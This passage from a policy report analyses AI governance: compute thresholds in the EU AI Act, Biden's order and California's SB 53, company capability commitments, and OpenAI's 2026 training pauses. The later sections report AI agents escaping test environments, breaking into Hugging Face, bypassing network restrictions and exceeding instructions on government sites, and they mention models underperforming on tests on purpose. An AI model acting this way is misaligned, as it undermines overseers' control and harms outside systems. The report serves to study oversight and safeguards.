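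For biological weapons, resilience means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. An attacker with advice from AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and these measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. For cyberattacks, resilience means helping hospitals, schools and power grids find and repair flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools were already far better than people at finding some kinds of flaw, and that defenders learned to use them. They admit that the change was painful and that teenagers could knock major websites offline.

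Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 Knight Institute essay puts resilience measures into four groups. Three contain what they call "no regret" policies: protecting democratic institutions, building technical knowledge and expertise, and direct defences such as early-warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth includes releasing models openly and encouraging competition, which would help if AI remains an ordinary technology but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing this fourth group cautiously and being ready to change course.

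This last recommendation is the least convincing part of the plan. Their own standard of robustness requires a policy to be helpful, or at least harmless, if its main assumptions are wrong, and they acknowledge that measures in the fourth group might not meet it. Nobody can recall a published model, so being ready to change course also has limited value. The AI Futures Project compares the problem to sanctions on terrorist groups, which are easier to tighten when money moves through a few large banks than through thousands of cryptocurrencies.

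Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively, on practical grounds, that restrictions may gain little time. The methods for building AI are widely known, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. In their 2026 Knight Institute essay, they estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, blocking access prevents only a small share of the harm unless governments use the delay to strengthen their defences.

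They leave room for some restrictions, but require stronger justification the more a measure relies on anticipated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They consider testing models before release a relatively mild step that could give defenders time, and treat export controls on chips as modest too. A ban on open models would need much stronger evidence.

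One weakness of resilience is that it requires many agencies and businesses to act. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the US government has a poor record at this kind of work, which partly explains why unilateral restrictions look attractive. A fair comparison of resilience and restrictions would therefore assume realistic performance for both. For example, a resilience programme that could avert 10% of the harm would avert only 3% if the government carried out 30% of it.

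### What both sides would do now

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and two of his *AI 2027* co-authors. At the time, those three expected AGI in 2030, 2033 and 2035, under a demanding definition: AI that can do virtually everything top humans can. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists many measures that both sides support despite their disagreement. They agree that developers should disclose their safety measures, and that independent auditors should examine models during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside safety researchers should, in their view, have legal protection. Both sides want governments to build the expertise to follow the industry and to watch for rapid AI progress made in secret. They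 also agree that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems.

RAND's recommendations overlap with much of this list, particularly on testing, monitoring and government expertise. These measures resemble the 1-unit preparation in the table. They cost far less than halting development, they are useful whether the probability of danger is low or high, and several make a timely warning more likely.

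Narayanan and Kapoor also describe what would count against their normal-technology view. They accept that things would not be normal if AGI of this kind were in use within a decade. They also say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better successors. Both sides therefore have a reason to measure the share of AI research that AI does, even though they expect different results.

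Both sides support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research despite disagreeing by decades about when AGI will arrive, so better forecasts would probably make little difference to these measures. Yet in 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had still not seen concrete federal action even on these. They blame a policymaking process in which too many people can block a decision.

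## Triggers for action: compute thresholds in law and capability thresholds at AI companies

After making easy preparations, planners still have to decide when to take more demanding steps. One way is to set a trigger, an observable value or event chosen in advance that leads to a stated action. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute as the trigger, while AI companies have used results from tests of dangerous abilities.

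### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must notify the European Commission within two weeks. They must also test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

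A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to rebut the presumption that it poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers of models above these thresholds had to tell the government about planned training runs, describe how they protected the models' weights, and share the results of any red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order didn't require the tests, but a developer with no results to share would have looked irresponsible. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

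California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and includes compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a report on each new model above the threshold and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

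All three rules mainly require developers to look for danger and report it. None requires a developer to stop training at a given amount of compute.

### The case for counting compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends training compute as a first filter for regulation. A regulator can't examine every model closely, so it needs an easy way to choose which ones to examine. Developers plan large training runs carefully, so they can estimate the compute before they start. A cloud provider can check the amount used without seeing the developer's data or methods. Cutting compute to avoid the law also makes the model worse, unless the developer has better methods.

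Compute also tracks a developer's budget. Heim and Koessler estimated that a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, counting only the cost of renting chips for the final run. A threshold at either level leaves out most universities and small companies. European law already sets a similar threshold for online platforms, which face extra duties once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

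A test of dangerous abilities would be a better guide to risk than compute, but nobody can run one before the model exists. The tests also take a lot of work, can miss an ability, and may give a false result if the developer or the model deliberately underperforms. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which safeguards those models need. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security during training, if developers could drop them once a model proved harmless.

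They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk" because the links from compute to error, ability and harm are all inexact. The harm a model does also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well people can defend themselves.

### The case against

In 2024, Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism of compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

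Developers can make models more capable without crossing a compute threshold. They can train a small model on the output of a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the compute used to train it. They can also let a model reason for longer when it answers, which adds nothing to training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that longer reasoning "threatens to break this entire approach". Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be difficult because the total would also depend on how people use the model.

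By the estimates given earlier, GPT-4.5 used at least 10^26 FLOP, while GPT-5 may have used less than 6 × 10^25. A rule that applied only to models above 10^26 could therefore have exempted GPT-5, the stronger model, while covering GPT-4.5. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because some of its duties apply to the whole company once it has trained any model above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold would probably have covered both models.

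Heim and Koessler's advice that regulators count only pre-training compute has also become outdated. They gave it partly because later training usually added about 1% to the total, and at most about 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general model. A year later, xAI may have used as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, so the EU and California were wiser to count both.

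But Heim and Koessler had suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety margin, citing estimates that improvements after pre-training could be worth 5 to 20 times as much compute. Epoch AI later estimated the gain from reasoning at about tenfold, which is within that range. A regulator worried about models at 10^26 who had followed their advice would have set the threshold at 10^25.

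Hooker's criticism is stronger against a law that uses compute to decide how dangerous a model is than against one that uses it to decide which models to test. This is because a mistake about which models to test leads to an unnecessary test or delays a necessary one. A delay is more serious, and it becomes more likely the longer a threshold goes unchanged.

### How a fixed threshold ages

Suppose that reaching some dangerous ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, and that better methods cut the requirement threefold each year. Two years later, it takes:

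10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

By then, models with this ability would fall below a threshold of 10^26 by a factor of nine. The next table uses the central estimate and the range for algorithmic progress from the biological anchors section.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.9 years |
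| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 years |

The cost falls even faster because chips improve too. If each dollar buys about twice as many operations after two years, the combined savings reduce the cost of a $70 million training run to about $4 million. Many more organisations could afford that, including some that the threshold was meant to exempt. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually weaken such rules.

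A fixed threshold covers more models over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. To forecast later years, they projected the total compute available for AI, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

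| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The forecast includes models sold anywhere, so it may overstate how many the EU will have to supervise, but the underlying database leaves out many less prominent models. Even the low end of the interval is more than three times the number in 2025.

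So there are good arguments for moving the threshold in either direction. Lowering it would keep models at a fixed level of ability covered, but far more developers would be regulated. If the threshold were raised instead, the workload would stay manageable, but newer models with abilities that once justified supervision would be exempt.

Kumar and Manning also examined a threshold that moves with the largest training run. A law covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This solves the workload problem but makes it easier for capable models to fall below the threshold. If the largest run keeps growing 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it will reach about 6 × 10^28 in mid-2028, and the threshold will be 6 × 10^27. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a developer could by then match Grok 4 with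 about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the threshold.

A moving threshold therefore makes sense for studying the newest models, whose abilities are not yet known, while a fixed or falling one makes more sense for a known danger, such as help with biological weapons. The AI Act's definition fits the first aim, since it refers to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations is now much too low, because training Grok 4 took 50 times as many.

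### Revision and enforcement

The Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, but it has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision.

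By April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to one. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. The duties had applied since August 2025 but were only due to become enforceable in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how strictly the Commission enforces them.

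The EU and California laws also took effect after models had crossed their compute thresholds. GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, 29 months before the EU's duties began to apply. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model above 10^26 was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked Biden's order, which used that threshold, and 11 months before California's SB 53 took effect. Biden's order could still have been useful in 2024, because developers had to report training runs they were planning. The EU and California rules became standing duties for developers that had already crossed the thresholds, so crossing them no longer gave a warning.

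### Commitments based on ability

AI companies use a model's abilities as the trigger instead of compute. In a conditional commitment, a company names a dangerous ability and the safeguards it must have in place by the time a model gains that ability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has to delay the model or stop work on it. A company that doubts the danger can accept such a commitment because it expects never to have to act on it.

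OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The 2025 edition has two capability levels. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and must also have them during development if the model reaches "Critical". For cyberattacks, Critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

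Capability thresholds don't become outdated the way compute thresholds do, because an ability is equally dangerous however little compute it took to develop. But the company usually designs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can also change the commitment.

Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A reasonable argument for this condition is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may reach the same ability first, and the pause may do little to reduce the danger. But leading companies are often close together, so a company with this condition might never have to pause. If every company adopts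 it, at most one can be far enough ahead for the commitment to apply.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused parts of its work several times in 2026, mostly because of things that had already gone wrong. In July, it suspended internal access to a model trained to work on problems for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), employees had seen new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

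The same month, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, then restored access case by case.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced a broader slowdown. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of AI development because of safety concerns.

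OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* explains that the slowdown covered only some research and training, and no products that customers were using. Still, OpenAI reported that its new security standards had caused great cost and delay, and that many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to safer systems.

The evidence about Astra fits the idea of a conditional commitment. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical abilities and, without waiting for proof, extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. The break-in was different because it came without warning from any threshold.

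Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the policy more loosely. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Outsiders can't tell when the company should have felt this, so it can't serve as a trigger. The same article mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved the central team responsible for judging severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said the leaders for each area of risk reported to its head of safety.

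OpenAI also introduced a much more precise trigger for individual tasks. If its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the inference it covers. A false alarm interrupts only one task for a short time, so OpenAI can make this trigger sensitive. Halting a whole training programme is far more disruptive, which makes it tempting to wait for stronger evidence.

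### How the September pause ended

On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company permanently stopped that run, then paused all other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

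OpenAI set two conditions for resuming. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own defences. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed other incidents from the summer, in which agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed.

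Training resumed on 1 October, less than a week after the announcement. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI had cut off internet access and had teams of agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found several previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a data-compression tool that many websites use. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in its own systems before training restarted.

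The pause therefore improved OpenAI's security, but outsiders had to rely on the company's statement that it had met its conditions. OpenAI announced the restart about three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, which had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a separate review earlier in the year, said they hadn't verified the repairs to those weaknesses.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

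GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks and is OpenAI's first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement, according to *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a report by the small technology site InfoCity. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters on dangerous requests. Conditional commitments are supposed to work this way, as long as the safeguards are adequate, but this also means that a model can be released even at the framework's highest level.

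The August and September pauses together stopped some kinds of training for about three weeks. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, stopping all progress for that long would have set OpenAI back by less than one point. A six-month halt would set it back by seven points, more than half the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. OpenAI has shown that it will accept a short delay after an incident, but it is still unknown whether a leading company would accept a long one while its competitors kept going.

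### The argument over slowing down together

Competition is the main reason some people want companies and countries to slow down together. After the Hugging Face break-in, prominent safety experts signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. Fortune interpreted this as a call mainly to the United States and China. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools for such coordination.

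Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2018, when he co-wrote OpenAI's "AI and Compute", he had argued for preparing in case progress was fast, but he now argued for slowing it. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

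Embedded evaluators would address the weakness in OpenAI's September pause, since they could independently check whether a company had met its conditions. But removing the pressure to keep up with rivals would take the other two steps, which no company can carry out alone.

President Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and he intended to keep it that way (quoted in Condon). This is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. It is a weaker objection to an agreement that also binds China, and Trump had agreed with President Xi that same week to share information about AI dangers. A large lead would also make a short American pause less risky.

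Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, didn't accept the call either, according to Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026). Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and noted that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in September. Meta's delay, like OpenAI's pauses, shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement. But voluntary delays depend on each company recognising the danger and being willing to lose time, and a model from the least careful company can still cause harm.

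Hsiao (2026), in *AI slowdown calls expose the financial strain of the frontier race*, observes that a coordinated slowdown could also give the companies calling for it financial relief, because they have to pay for successive rounds of research while building capacity for their customers. Hsiao adds that no public evidence shows this motivated the calls. Even if it did, the break-ins happened, and the case for preventing more of them doesn't depend on the companies' motives.

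### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger is early enough if people can finish their response before the danger arrives. OpenAI's cyber threshold failed this test in 2026. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, but it didn't conclude until 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical level. Either the agents were running on a model less capable than Astra, and the threshold was too high to prevent this kind of harm, or they were running on Astra, and OpenAI measured its abilities too late.

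There was also a more basic problem with timing, because the harm happened during training and testing, before OpenAI had released the models involved. A company can only test an ability once a model has it, and by then the model may already be running on computers with weak security. By contrast, a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it begins. This supports Heim and Koessler's suggestion that large training runs should have strong security from the start, even though compute is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the finished model.

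For a measure of ability that grows at a steady rate, it is possible to work out how early the trigger must be:

Highest safe trigger = dangerous level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

Response time includes the wait for the next test and the time needed to build safeguards. Suppose a government wants safeguards ready before AI can do a month of skilled work (167 hours) on its own. If tests take place every two months and the safeguards take six months to build, the response could take eight months.

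| Time horizon doubles every | Doublings in eight months | Highest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 76 hours |
| 4 months | 2 | 42 hours |
| 89 days | 2.7 | 25 hours |

At the four-month rate, the government has to act when AI can do about one week of work. Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing forecasts when AI can do several-week software projects, but that milestone would come too late to trigger government action.

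A lower trigger gives more time but causes more false alarms, since progress may slow or the ability may turn out to be harmless. The more immediate problem is that all three triggers in the table are above 16 hours, beyond which METR considers its time horizons unreliable. A government that adopted any of them today couldn't be confident of knowing when AI had reached it. It would first have to pay for longer tests, or else choose a trigger below 16 hours, which METR's estimates suggest the leading models had already passed by spring 2026.
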